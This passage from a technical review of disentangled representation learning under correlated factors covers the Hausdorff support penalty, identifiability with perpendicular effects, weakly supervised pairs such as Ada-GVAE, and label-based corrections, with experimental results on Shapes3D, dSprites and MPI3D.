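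The same test showed why modularity alone is not enough. A latent that took half its input from a nuisance variable scored 0.86 for modularity but 0.35 for minimality. A latent of pure noise, unrelated to any factor, scored 0.78 for modularity and 0.00 for minimality.

In the 2026 revision, Almudévar and colleagues constructed four factors with five values each. They separately varied how strongly the factors depended on each other and how much each latent mixed them. Changing the sample size of 5,000 or the 20 bins per latent made little difference. When each latent encoded exactly one factor, only minimality and sufficiency reached 1 at every level of dependence. MIG, SAP and the DCI disentanglement score fell short of 1 even with independent factors. At the strongest dependence, MIG, SAP, modularity and the FactorVAE score did not reach their maximum for any code.

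At that strongest setting, though, the construction makes all four factors identical. Every mixture of them is then a perfect copy of each one, so minimality and sufficiency must be 1 regardless of the code. When two properties always vary together in the test data, no score can distinguish a latent that encodes one from a latent that encodes the other.

They also tested the scores on trained models. For each of dSprites, MPI3D and Shapes3D, they trained 36 encoders, using six architectures and six training objectives. They then made the factors dependent at the evaluation stage, by correlating one, two or three pairs or by making one factor depend on all the others. For each level of dependence, they ranked the encoders by every score and compared the rankings with two measures of usefulness.

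One measure was how accurately a classifier trained on 1,000 examples could predict a factor from a single latent. When the factors were independent, sufficiency agreed with the ranking by this accuracy better than the other scores did. Its agreement stayed stable when the factors were dependent, while the other scores' agreement dropped sharply. This is encouraging but not very surprising, since sufficiency also measures what a single latent reveals about a factor.

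The other was the interventional robustness score, which is high if a latent responds to changes in one factor and stays constant when the others change. This score is much closer to the usual meaning of disentanglement. Minimality agreed with it on all three datasets and at every level of dependence, whereas most other scores agreed with it weakly or ranked the encoders in the opposite order.

The encoders stayed the same while the dependence varied. The experiment therefore tested whether a score remains reliable on correlated test images, not how well it detects mixing caused by correlated training. A natural next step would be to compute minimality for models like those of Träuble and colleagues.

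The binning method also can't be used directly as a training objective, because its scores don't change smoothly with the latents. The number of bins grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in a factor or a part of the code.

### Decorrelated test images and shifted correlations

Researchers can avoid inherited information by changing the test data instead of the score. They can compute the usual scores on images with independent factors, or train a predictor at one correlation and test it at another. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* proposes the second as a measure of disentanglement. The requirements differ:

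| Measurement | Labels | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Minimality and sufficiency | each factor to be scored | one sample, which may be correlated |
| Usual scores on decorrelated images | each factor to be scored | a sample in which the factors are independent |
| Prediction under correlation shift | the factor to be predicted | two samples with different correlations |

(In practice, researchers often need labels for the other factor as well, in order to build the decorrelated or shifted sample.)

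A decorrelated sample is easy to draw from a synthetic dataset, because its makers have already rendered every combination. With photographs, one has to find enough of the rare combinations. The 100 fruits yield a balanced set of only 20, because they include just five red bananas and five yellow strawberries. For size and viewing angle at σ = 0.2, the rarest combinations are practically absent, so someone would have to make new pictures. Images of these combinations also lie far from the training data, so a poor score may partly reflect the encoder extrapolating badly.

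Decorrelating the test images doesn't fix the scores' other weaknesses. Träuble and colleagues found no clear trend on independent test factors as long as they averaged over all factors. Decorrelation works best together with a score for the specific pair of correlated factors.

The results of prediction under a shift are easier to interpret. In the height example, suppose a predictor learns to estimate height from the sum latent alone, in a population where height and foot length have a correlation of 0.8. Its best estimate is the average of the two properties, which explains 90% of the variance in height. The same predictor explains 50% in a population with no correlation, and only 10% if the correlation reverses to −0.8. A latent that encodes height alone would give 100% in all three populations.

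The predictor must use only one latent. If it can use both the sum and the difference, it recovers height exactly, so its accuracy doesn't drop even though the code is fully entangled.

A predictor with access to several latents can also fail the test when the latents are separate. In the linear example from *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, ordinary regression explains 91.9% of the variance at the training correlation of 0.8. Each noisy measurement depends on only one factor, but the regression estimates each factor as 0.81 times its own measurement plus 0.14 times the other, because the second measurement helps compensate for noise in the first. The share of variance explained falls to 87.6% when the correlation disappears, and by the same formulas it would fall to 83.3% at −0.8. An estimate based only on a factor's own measurement explains 90.9% at every correlation,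 which is slightly worse than the regression at 0.8 but better at 0 and −0.8.

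## Replacing independence with a full range of factor combinations

Height and foot length are correlated, but every combination of the two can occur: tall people with short feet are rare, but they exist. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim et al., 2022) proposes training models to find latents whose values can occur in every combination, which is a weaker requirement than independence.

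The support of a distribution is the set of combinations with non-zero probability. Two factors have a factorised support, or full support, if any value of one can occur with any value of the other. Independent factors always have full support, but dependent factors can have it too. The 100 fruits in the earlier example include red bananas and yellow strawberries, so shape and colour have full support even though they share 0.53 bits of information. Without those ten unusual fruits, the support would no longer be full.

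Full support can distinguish a code that separates the factors from one that mixes them. Suppose height h and foot length f each run from 0 to 1 and every combination occurs. A code with one latent for each factor then has full support. A code that uses the sum h + f and the difference h − f does not. The sum runs from 0 to 2 and the difference from −1 to 1, but a person whose sum is 2 must have h = f = 1, so their difference can only be 0. Plotted against each other, the sum and difference fill a diamond and leave the corners of the surrounding square empty. Both results hold regardless of how common each combination is.

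But full support alone does not guarantee a separate code. If h and f are normally distributed, they have no upper or lower limit, and neither do their sum and difference, so both codes have full support. Even when the factors have limits, a curved code can fill the square. Let one latent be height and the other a person's percentile for foot length among people of the same height. Every combination of these latents occurs, and the latents are independent, but raising the height latent still makes the feet longer. Roth and colleagues therefore rely on the same built-in tendencies of autoencoders that earlier methods did.

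Yixin Wang and Michael Jordan reached the same principle in 2021 from a causal definition of disentanglement. They also proposed a penalty based on the Hausdorff distance, a measure of how far apart two sets are. Roth and colleagues, who learned of this work only later, apply their own version to pairs of latents.

### The Hausdorff penalty

In general, the Hausdorff distance is the furthest that any point of either set lies from the other set. Here one set contains the codes of real images and the other contains every recombination of their latent values. Each real code is also one of the recombinations, so only the distances from recombinations to real codes matter. For two latents and a batch of images, the calculation is:

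1. Encode each image, using the encoder's means as its code.
2. Combine every value of the first latent with every value of the second.
3. For each combination, find the distance to the nearest code of a real image.
4. Take the largest of these distances.

Suppose three people have the codes (0, 0) for short with short feet, (0, 1) for short with long feet and (1, 1) for tall with long feet. Recombining the values gives one new point, (1, 0), which is a distance of 1 from the nearest real code, so the penalty is 1. If we add one tall person with short feet, the penalty drops to 0. It stays at 0 if we then add a thousand people of the two common types, because the penalty depends only on which combinations occur.

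Now rotate the codes of these four people by 45 degrees, which gives a sum-and-difference code on the same scale:

| Person | Separate code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Short, short feet | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Short, long feet | (0, 1) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Tall, short feet | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Tall, long feet | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

Each mixed latent takes three values, so there are nine combinations. Five of them do not occur in the data, and each of the five is 0.71 from the nearest combination that does occur. The penalty is 0 for the representation that separates the factors and 0.71 for the one that mixes them.

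Halving all the codes would halve the penalty, and a model could eliminate it by giving every image the same code. Roth and colleagues prevent this by keeping the reconstruction term, since a decoder can't rebuild different images from identical codes. Their full loss is

reconstruction error + γ · (Hausdorff penalties, summed over pairs of latents) + β · KL term,

where γ and β are adjustable weights. With γ = 0 this is the β-VAE. With β = 0 the KL term disappears, and the factorised prior disappears with it.

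Working with pairs keeps the calculation small. A batch of 64 images gives 4,096 combinations for two latents, but about a billion billion for all ten. A dataset is also more likely to contain every combination of two factors than every combination of six. Roth and colleagues used 25 of the 45 possible pairs by default, which made training about 15% slower than for a β-VAE but faster than for FactorVAE. Averaging the distances instead of taking the largest lowered the DCI disentanglement score from 76.9 to 61.1 out of 100 on independent factors and from 55.9 to 33.5 with one correlated pair.

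### Correlated pairs and a shared confounder

Roth and colleagues trained more than 20,000 models on Shapes3D, dSprites and MPI3D. They used Träuble and colleagues' sampling formula but correlated up to three pairs of factors at once, with σ = 0.1, a stronger correlation than any in the earlier study. In the shared confounder setting, they correlated one factor with all the others at σ = 0.2. They computed every score on images with independent factors.

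The table gives the median DCI disentanglement scores for Shapes3D, out of 100:

| Training data | β-VAE | β-VAE with penalty | Penalty without KL term |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 70.7 | 91.2 | 78.3 |
| One pair | 71.6 | 80.9 | 77.8 |
| Two pairs | 55.6 | 67.6 | 56.0 |
| Three pairs | 37.1 | 47.9 | 47.5 |
| Shared confounder | 38.0 | 63.5 | 46.2 |

Adding the penalty to the β-VAE improved the score in every row, by 67% with the shared confounder. But scores still fell as more factors became correlated. With or without the penalty, the β-VAE scored 47% lower on three correlated pairs than on uncorrelated data. With the confounder, the penalty reduced the loss relative to uncorrelated data from 46% to 30%.

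The penalty also raised the score by 20.5 points when no factors were correlated, more than it did with one, two or three correlated pairs. Much of the benefit may therefore have little to do with correlation. Part of it could come from tuning, because Roth and colleagues compared the methods at their best settings, and the combined method has two weights to adjust while the β-VAE has one.

Correlating one pair of factors, the object's shape and size, made almost no difference to the β-VAE's score. The model may still have mixed them, because a model that mixes one pair completely and separates everything else still scores 87, as calculated earlier for Shapes3D. The choice of pair also matters. When floor and wall colour were correlated instead, three quarters of the β-VAEs scored 59.0 or less. Without a pairwise entanglement score for these models, we can't tell how much of the improvement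 came from separating the correlated factors and how much from separating the others.

On dSprites, a single pair was enough to do serious damage:

| Training data | β-VAE | β-VAE with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 32.2 | 49.9 |
| One pair | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Two pairs | 7.5 | 17.3 |
| Shared confounder | 11.4 | 15.8 |

The penalty doubled the score with one correlated pair, but the score was still well below that of an ordinary β-VAE on independent factors. On MPI3D, the penalty also raised the score, from 25.6 to 32.8 without correlation and from 11.6 to 14.3 with three correlated pairs.

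Roth and colleagues then tested what happens when the correlation changes between training and test. They trained Shapes3D models at a range of correlations, encoded test images with different correlations, and trained decision trees to predict the factors from the codes. The penalty made little difference for small shifts, where predictions were already accurate, but improved predictions by up to 28% for large ones. The improvement reached almost 80% when the trees could use only the most informative latent for each factor, which is stronger evidence that individual latents had become cleaner.

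The Hausdorff distance can also be used as a measurement, because computing it requires no labels. Models with a smaller distance on the training images tended to have better disentanglement scores on test images, although the relationship weakened as the correlation got stronger. However, a small distance does not prove disentanglement. Raising β in an ordinary β-VAE also reduced the distance by pushing the latents towards independence, but it made disentanglement worse on correlated data.

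### Combinations too rare to appear in a batch

The sampling formula gives every combination some probability, so all the correlated datasets in these experiments had full support in the strict sense. However, a finite sample can still lack the rarest combinations. At σ = 0.2, an extreme corner has a weight of e^−12.5 relative to the most common combinations, or about 4 in a million. At σ = 0.1, the relative weight is e^−50, or about 2 in 10²².

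A training run in Roth and colleagues' experiments used 300,000 batches of 64 images, or about 19 million images. At σ = 0.2, the smallest object at the largest viewing angle would appear once or twice. At σ = 0.1, this combination has a probability of 1 in 10²², so it would never appear, and training would proceed as if it were impossible.

The penalty is even more limited, because it considers only one batch at a time. We can estimate its typical size for two continuous factors, a batch of 64 images and codes on the same scale as the factors:

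| Factors | Separate code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Correlated, σ = 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

With independent factors, the separate code gets the lower penalty, as intended. With strongly correlated factors, the images in a batch form a narrow diagonal band, and the separate code leaves two large empty corners. The mixed code rotates the band by 45 degrees so that it nearly fills a long thin rectangle, and therefore gets the lower penalty. These are rough estimates, and a model that stretched its difference latent would get a higher penalty. But they suggest why the penalty didn't stop the decline, and why much of its benefit may come from factors outside the correlated pairs.

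Some datasets lack certain combinations of factor values altogether. Montero and colleagues created such datasets in 2021 by excluding combinations from training. According to Roth and colleagues, unsupervised methods that assume independence failed to disentangle the factors in these experiments and in a 2022 follow-up. The follow-up also raised doubts about whether disentangled latents help a model with combinations it has not seen. Full support does not hold in such datasets, so a penalty that pushes towards it need not favour the true factors.

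### Perpendicular effects and full support

Full support is much more informative when the factors' effects on the image are also perpendicular. Simon and colleagues proved that under these two conditions, the images determine the factors up to reordering and rescaling. The factors don't have to be independent, and training doesn't need labels.

They illustrate the idea with a ball on a rectangular field. We can describe its position by its distances along the two sides of the field, x and y, or by its distance and direction from a fixed point. In both descriptions, the two numbers have perpendicular effects on the ball's position. But the ball can be further away toward a corner than toward a side, so the possible distances depend on the direction, and only x and y have full support. They still have full support if the ball is usually near one diagonal, as long as it sometimes goes everywhere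 else.

(The shape of the field matters. If the field were a slice of a ring, the distance and direction from the ring's centre would have full support, and x and y would not.)

The theorem has the following assumptions:

- The map from factors to images is invertible and analytic, which means that its behaviour near one point determines it everywhere.
- At every point, the effects of any two factors are perpendicular.
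- The factors have limited ranges and full support, so that after rescaling each factor, the possible combinations fill a square, a cube or its higher-dimensional equivalent.
- A technical condition applies to any two models that meet these requirements and produce the same images. At each point, a rotation relates the directions of their latents' effects. If this rotation stays the same when any single latent varies, it must also stay the same when several vary together.

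The proof compares two such models and examines the map between their latents. Apart from stretching individual latents, this map can only rotate or reflect small regions. It must also take the boundary of one box to the boundary of the other, edges to edges and corners to corners. Along an edge, the rotation can therefore only reorder the latents or reverse their signs. One edge for each latent meets at a corner, so the rotation doesn't change there when any single latent varies. The technical condition extends this to joint changes, and analyticity extends it from the corner to the whole box. Each latent of one model therefore corresponds to a single latent of the other.

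Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem concerns learning without assumptions about the model and the data, so it isn't contradicted by Simon and colleagues' result, which they describe as a challenge to it. The rotated codes in the theorem's proof can still have full support, but their effects are generally no longer perpendicular.

Requiring factors to have perpendicular effects is demanding. Simon and colleagues make this requirement part of the definition of a meaningful factor, not something to check in a dataset. Two properties that change overlapping sets of pixels may therefore not count as separate factors, even if a person can easily tell them apart. In that case, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a model will find the properties a person has in mind.

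### The test on 720 flow models

To test the theorem, Simon and colleagues generated data from 3, 6 or 9 factors, either independent or dependent. They turned the factors into observations with two families of functions, in which the factors' effects on the observation are perpendicular to each other. They trained 60 normalizing flows in each of these 12 settings, 30 with a penalty on effects that are not perpendicular and 30 without, for a total of 720 models. The penalty is the bracketed term in Reizinger and colleagues' formula.

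All the models fitted the data about equally well, but the flows without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors. The flows with the penalty did much better and often came close to perfect recovery. Their results were similar for independent and dependent factors, so dependence did little harm once the effects were perpendicular.

However, the data were much easier than strongly correlated images. To ensure full support, Simon and colleagues typically drew a quarter of the dependent samples uniformly from all combinations, so every combination was at least a quarter as likely as it would be with uniform, independent factors. By contrast, on Shapes3D at σ = 0.2, the rarest combination of size and viewing angle is about 100,000 times less likely than with independent factors.

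Recovery was also weaker with nine factors. Some models learned a latent space that folded over itself, which still fitted the data well but broke the theorem's assumptions. Simon and colleagues added another penalty to keep points near the boundary in the right place, although this requires some knowledge of the factors' ranges. Their method calculates the full Jacobian at every training step, which takes too much computation for images, so these experiments used short lists of numbers instead.

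### Why a learned prior changes the result

The theorem doesn't conflict with Proposition 1, which assumes a fixed, factorised prior. In their experiments with dependent factors, Simon and colleagues let the model learn its prior, using a second flow that can represent dependence between latents.

In the height example, such a model can use one latent for height and another for foot length, and learn a correlation of 0.8 between them in the prior. It then generates the right number of tall people with long feet and avoids the 0.51 nats per image that the same code would add to a VAE's loss.

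A learned prior removes the reward for mixing the factors but doesn't add one for separating them, because the sum-and-difference code fits equally well if the prior adapts to it. In the two-pixel example, both codes also have perpendicular effects. If height and foot length have limited ranges, full support distinguishes the two codes, which is why the theorem needs both conditions. A VAE's diagonal posterior encourages perpendicular effects, as the experiments that replaced it showed, but nothing in the VAE's loss favours full support.

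Roth and colleagues' method without the KL term avoids the problem in another way, by having no prior. If the fixed prior were the main obstacle, dropping it should help when factors are strongly correlated. It did help on MPI3D, where the best β was 0 in every setting. On Shapes3D, the version with the KL term did better in every setting, though only by 0.4 points with three correlated pairs. One possible reason is that the KL term also penalizes low noise. Without it, a model can shrink the noise in its latents almost to nothing, and that noise encourages perpendicular effects.

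### Missing corners in energy-limited networks

The range of combinations also matters in networks that have neither a prior nor noise. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) studies autoencoders inspired by neurons. Like firing rates, their latents can't be negative, and training minimises their energy use, measured by the squared latents and squared connection weights.

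A latent that can't be negative needs an offset large enough to keep its lowest value at zero or above, and a larger offset uses more energy. Suppose two uncorrelated factors each run from −1 to 1. Two separate latents need an offset of 1 each, which uses 1² + 1² = 2 units of energy. A single latent for their sum needs an offset of 2 if both factors can be at their lowest together, which uses 2² = 4 units. If the combinations where both factors are near their lowest are removed, so that the sum never drops below −1.2, the mixed latent needs an offset of only 1.2. This uses 1.44 units, so mixing the factors now takes less energy than separating them.

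For linear networks that reconstruct their input perfectly, Dorrell and colleagues derived the exact condition under which the best code represents factors separately. The condition depends on both the factors' extreme values and their correlations, but if every combination of extreme values occurs in the data, the best code is separate however strongly the factors are correlated. In one demonstration, they removed a single data point at one of these extreme combinations, and the best code changed from separate to mixed.

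They then tested nonlinear networks on three tasks. In the first, the network received an image with one bright pixel and had to output the pixel's region and its position within that region. In the second, the network had to reconstruct a set of factor values. The third used an autoencoder with quantised latents, which can take only certain fixed values, on realistic images from the Isaac3D dataset. In each task, they made the factors dependent either by cutting off corners of their joint range or by adding correlation while keeping the full range.

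For the same amount of dependence, removing data from the corners of the range caused far more mixing than adding correlation. Removing data from the middle also did relatively little harm. Mixing was measured with conditional mutual information, which leaves out inherited information.

Unlike VAEs, these networks are not trained to make their latents independent, so correlation alone creates less pressure to mix factors. In a VAE with a fixed prior, that pressure exists even when every corner is present. The result for a single data point also depends on perfect reconstruction. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed the network to trade accuracy for lower energy, it ignored very rare points. A corner that makes up a few millionths of the data might therefore have no more influence than an empty one.

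### Recombined images and decomposed sounds

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* applies the idea of full support to images instead of distances between codes. The method encodes two images, takes some latents from one and the rest from the other, and decodes the result. If each latent holds one attribute, the new image should look realistic. If size and viewing angle share two latents, swapping only one of those latents may produce a combination that doesn't occur. The method uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to score how realistic the new image is, and a second loss checks that encoding the image gives back the latents that produced it.

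On the standard version of Shapes3D, where the factors are independent, this method reached a DCI score of 0.84, compared with 0.72 for the next best method. Both losses were necessary. In a separate comparison, the score was 0.89 with both and 0.18 with neither.

Strong correlation could cause a problem here similar to the one with the Hausdorff penalty. The diffusion model learns what is realistic from the same training images, so it assigns a low probability to rare combinations, such as a tiny object at an extreme angle. A separate code produces such combinations whenever it recombines two ordinary images, so the loss would penalise it for being able to generate them, much as a fixed prior does.

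*Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (Ziogas, Al Shehhi and colleagues, 2026) uses knowledge about the signal instead of full support. Its method is for sound and similar signals and has no decoder. It splits a recording into frequency components, then encodes each in its own group of latents. Training keeps these groups apart while requiring that together they account for the code of the original recording.

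On a simulated benchmark with a correlated test set, the method scored 0.36 on DCI disentanglement, compared with 0.04 for a β-VAE. Slow feature analysis, an older technique that looks for slowly changing quantities, scored slightly higher at 0.39. Wav2vec2, a large pretrained speech model, scored 0.48, but this fell to 0.17 when Ziogas and colleagues reduced its output to the same number of dimensions as their method's output. They found that the score rises with the number of dimensions even for random codes, so the 0.48 is hard to interpret.

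The results also depended on which filters the method used to split the signal. With a different set, it scored 0.23 on the same benchmark. Ziogas and colleagues conclude that the approach works when factors occupy different frequency bands, as they partly do in speech. Object size and viewing angle don't naturally divide this way, so the method offers no obvious way to separate them in images.

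## Training with labels or paired images

In the Shapes3D models that Träuble and colleagues examined most closely, the latent axes mixed size and viewing angle, but the two factors still formed a tilted grid. A few labelled images can be enough to line this grid up with the axes. Pairs of images that differ in one factor can also help to separate the factors, as can labels for the whole training set, though these labels usually cost the most to collect.

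### Correcting a trained model with a few labels

Träuble and colleagues corrected their models after training, using a small set of images for which they knew the values of the two correlated factors:

1. Train decision trees to predict each factor from all the latents, and pick the latent that contributes most to each prediction.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the two factors from these two latents.
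3. Replace the two latents with the regression's predictions.

The regression needs few labels because it has few coefficients to estimate. In the height example with ρ = 0.8, undoing the sum-and-difference code requires h = 0.95z₁ + 0.32z₂ and f = 0.95z₁ − 0.32z₂. These equations have four coefficients, plus a constant for each factor if the averages aren't zero.

The table gives the average pairwise entanglement scores for size and viewing angle over 180 models:

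| Labels | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

A hundred labels, covering only about 0.02% of the images in Shapes3D, removed most of the mixing. At σ = 0.4, the corrected score is close to the 0.08 of models trained on independent factors. At σ = 0.2, it stays at 0.15 regardless of the number of labels, so a shortage of labels can't explain the remaining mixing.

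One likely cause is that some models spread size and viewing angle over more than two latents. The regression then lacks part of the information, and the latents left out of it remain mixed. The method also fails for factors without a natural order. Linear regression can predict size because larger objects lie further along some direction in the latent space, but there is no reason to expect ten arbitrarily numbered colours to lie in order along a line.

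For these cases, Träuble and colleagues replaced the regression with a small neural network that treats each factor value as a separate category. They trained it on 1,000 labelled images in which the factors were independent. At σ = 0.2, the scores changed as follows:

| Correlated pair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Object colour and size | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Object colour and viewing angle | 0.25 | 0.20 |
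| Size and viewing angle | 0.37 | 0.26 |

The network helped with colour, but for size and viewing angle it did much worse than the linear regression, which reached 0.15 with the same number of labels. The network's labels are also harder to obtain, because they require a sample that includes the rare combinations.

Neither correction changes the decoder, which still takes the old latents as input. To change an object's size in an image, a user therefore has to convert the corrected values back to the old latents first. This is easy for a linear regression, but a network that outputs categories has no simple inverse.

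### How Ada-GVAE learns from pairs

Two neighbouring frames from a video of a robot arm usually have most of their factors in common. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, used pairs like this as a substitute for labels. Their main algorithm, Ada-GVAE, is a β-VAE that receives two images at a time. It gets no information about which factors changed or how many:

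1. Encode both images, which gives each latent two Gaussian distributions, one per image.
2. For each latent, compute the KL divergence between its two distributions. A small divergence means that the latent hardly changed.
3. Set a threshold halfway between the smallest and the largest divergence, and treat every latent below it as shared.
4. For each shared latent, average the two means and the two variances, and use the result for both images. Keep the other latents as they are.
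5. Decode both images and apply the usual β-VAE loss to each.

(Träuble and colleagues describe the shared latents as those with the *largest* divergences. This looks like a slip, since the original paper uses the smallest.)

After step 4, a shared latent has the same distribution for both images, so only the latents that the algorithm did not average can encode differences between the images.

Locatello and colleagues compared 6,000 models trained on pairs of images with 9,000 unsupervised ones, on five datasets with independent factors. Ada-GVAE and a close variant consistently beat the unsupervised methods, and Ada-GVAE did better when fewer factors changed between the two images. The best value of β was usually 1, so the pairs seem to have made extra pressure towards independence unnecessary. This is promising because that pressure does harm when factors are correlated.

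### Pairs that keep the correlation

Träuble and colleagues then trained Ada-GVAE on the three Shapes3D variants with correlated factors. To build a pair, they picked one factor at random to change and kept all the others fixed. If it was one of the two correlated factors, they drew its new value from those that usually occur with the other factor's value. A large object seen from a high angle might appear again from a slightly different high angle, but hardly ever from a low one. Both images in a pair follow the correlation, so the pairing doesn't give the model extra examples of unusual combinations.

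Correlation makes these changes smaller but not negligible. For continuous factors at σ = 0.2, the sampling formula gives an average change of about a fifth of the factor's range, compared with a third for independent factors.

The 360 models trained this way were much better disentangled than the unsupervised ones. Many reached a perfect DCI disentanglement score, whatever the strength of the correlation. The score averages over all factors, but a single mixed pair would lower it, so a perfect score is good evidence that the model separated the correlated pair. In the best model trained at σ = 0.2, one latent followed size and another followed viewing angle. Unfairness between the correlated factors also fell sharply, in some cases to zero. Not every model scored perfectly, and without pairwise entanglement scores we can't tell how many of the others still mixed the correlated pair.

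Another 1,020 models learned from pairs that sometimes broke the correlation, as if an experimenter could intervene on the scene. There were two versions:

- In the first, a hidden common cause was responsible for the correlation. Changing either of the two factors could then give it any value, regardless of the other. Träuble and colleagues trained 720 models this way.
- In the second, one factor caused the other. The cause could take any new value, but a new value for the effect still had to suit its cause. The 300 models in this version included some trained at σ = 0.1, the strongest correlation in the study.

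The results were similarly good, but this test is less demanding because some of the images show combinations that the correlation makes rare. Most pairs still followed the correlation, since it involved only two of the six factors in Shapes3D.

All 1,380 paired models used Shapes3D. *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) tested pairs on more realistic images of a robot finger with three joints next to a cube. The dataset has seven factors: the three joint angles, the cube's two position coordinates, its rotation and its colour. Some of these depend on each other because the finger can't pass through the cube or the floor, which rules out certain combinations. The paper trained 1,080 β-VAEs, half without supervision and half on pairs that differed in one factor.

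Only models trained on pairs of images fully separated the factors, and 29% of them had a DCI score above 0.99. A completely mixed pair of factors would have limited the score to about 0.90. When Dittadi and colleagues changed one latent at a time in highly disentangled models, the fingertip moved through the cube or the floor. The models had therefore separated the factors well enough to produce physically impossible scenes, even though the training data did not include every combination of factor values.

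However, the dependence between factors in this dataset is a side effect of the scene, and there was no version without that dependence for comparison. The results also depended on the network, since none of the models captured all seven factors with the smaller architecture from earlier studies. This is probably because rotating the cube or moving the lower joint changes so few pixels.

### Why pairs can outweigh the reward for mixing

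A mixed code fits correlated images better than a separate one, but it describes the difference between two paired images less well. Suppose two photographs show people of the same height whose foot lengths differ by Δ. Only the foot-length latent changes in a separate code, but both latents change in the sum-and-difference code. If the algorithm lets only one latent differ, it has to average the other across the two images. The decoded height and foot length are then both off by Δ/4 in each image, whichever latent the algorithm averages.

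We can compare this error with the likelihood gained by mixing. In the earlier two-pixel example, if the decoder assumes noise with variance v in each pixel, the error costs Δ²/(16v) nats per image. If the pairs keep the correlation, the average value of Δ² is 2(1 − ρ²). The table uses v = 0.01 and assumes that, as in Shapes3D, a third of the pairs involve a change in one of the correlated factors:

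| Correlation ρ | Reward for mixing, in nats | Cost when a correlated factor changes | Average cost over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 11.4 | 3.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.95 | 1.16 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

At ρ = 0.8, the penalty for mixing is about three times the reward. The penalty is inversely proportional to the noise variance, so it is larger for a decoder that reproduces images more precisely. At ρ = 0.95, the reward exceeds the average penalty, because a stronger correlation increases the reward and reduces the penalty by limiting how much one factor can change alone. Pairs that keep the correlation might therefore fail to prevent mixing if the correlation is strong enough. Interventions avoid this problem by allowing larger changes.

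The calculation assumes that the algorithm is given the information that only one factor has changed, but Ada-GVAE isn't. If some latents don't change at all, its threshold is half the largest divergence, and it doesn't average any latent whose divergence is above that value. In the two-pixel example with little noise, a change in foot length produces equal divergences in the sum and difference latents. Ada-GVAE would then average neither, and the mixed code would incur no penalty. The Shapes3D models separated the factors anyway, perhaps because the divergences were rarely this equal during training. Locatello and colleagues suggest that giving the algorithm the number of changed factors, where it is known, could improve the results further.

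### What the pairs have to contain

Locatello and colleagues also proved that a model that exactly reproduces the distribution of pairs must be disentangled. Their theorem assumes that the number of changed factors is known and constant, and that the set of shared factors varies enough across pairs to single out each factor. It also assumes that the factors are independent, so it doesn't cover correlated factors.

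Later theorems relax this assumption. Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations*, proved that a model can identify the latents from changes to a few of them at a time, even when their continuous distribution is unknown. But how finely the model can separate the latents depends on which ones change together. If size and viewing angle always change as a block, the theorem guarantees only that the model can separate this block from everything else. If size changes with angle in some pairs and with colour in others, the two blocks overlap only in size, so the model can recover size on its own.

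*Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) studies factors that cause one another, so a single intervention can change several of them. If the sun moves lower, for example, the shadows become longer, so both factors differ between the two images. The remainder, which is the difference between a shadow's actual length and the length expected from the sun's position, stays the same. This is the same idea as the height-and-remainder code, in which the latents are independent although the factors are not.

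Brehmer and colleagues use this in a VAE that first encodes an image into independent latents of this kind, then converts them into the causal factors with a learned function. The model can therefore keep an independent prior without forcing the factors to be independent. They proved that pairs of images from before and after an intervention determine the factors and their causal relations, up to relabelling and rescaling. In tests on simple simulated images, including images of a robot arm that operates light switches, their models recovered both.

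The proof requires interventions on every factor, one at a time, and each intervention must set its factor to a value that doesn't depend on the factor's usual causes. It also assumes that no hidden cause affects two factors, as age affects both height and foot length. The correlation-preserving pairs used by Träuble and colleagues don't meet these conditions, because when one correlated factor changed, its new value depended on the other. Neither this theorem nor the one by Locatello and colleagues therefore explains their experimental success with these pairs.

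The hardest requirement to meet in practice is that the factors sometimes change separately. A robot can meet it by moving one joint while keeping the others still. But two photographs of the same child a year apart will usually show both greater height and longer feet, and no ordinary pair shows longer feet with everything else unchanged. Träuble and colleagues note a similar limit in fairness applications, where it may be impossible to intervene on attributes such as sex or race.

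Incorrect information about the pairs also makes results worse. Locatello and colleagues tested older methods that need to be told which factors changed, and scores fell when the researchers named only one of several factors that had changed. Pairs don't remove a VAE's dependence on overlapping pixels either, as Ada-GVAE's poor results on XYSquares showed.

### Why full labels are not enough

If every training image has labels for both factors, a model could learn to predict each factor directly and use the predictions as its latents. This works if the images show the factors clearly. If they don't, the model uses the correlation to help guess one factor from the other, and the latents become mixed again.

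The earlier linear example from *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, with noisy measurements and a correlation of 0.8, shows how this happens. The table compares ordinary regression with two alternatives. One forces the two predictions to be independent, and the other requires them to be independent only among examples with the same value of a factor. The first two columns of numbers are the weights that each prediction gives to the two measurements. The rest give the share of variance explained, and the last column follows from the same formulas:

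| Training | Own measurement | Other measurement | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0 | Correlation −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.81 | 0.14 | 91.9% | 87.6% | 83.3% |
| Independent predictions | 1.07 | −0.46 | 69.8% | 65.0% | 60.1% |
| Conditionally independent predictions | 0.91 | 0 | 90.9% | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Ordinary regression uses foot length as a clue to height, which stops helping when the correlation disappears.

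Independent predictions are less accurate even on the training data, because canceling the correlation requires subtracting almost half of the other measurement from each one. If both measurements are 1 standard deviation above average, both predictions are only 0.61 standard deviations above. If one measurement is 1 above and the other 1 below, the predictions are 1.53 above and 1.53 below. The method makes tall people with long feet look more average than they are and exaggerates unusual combinations.

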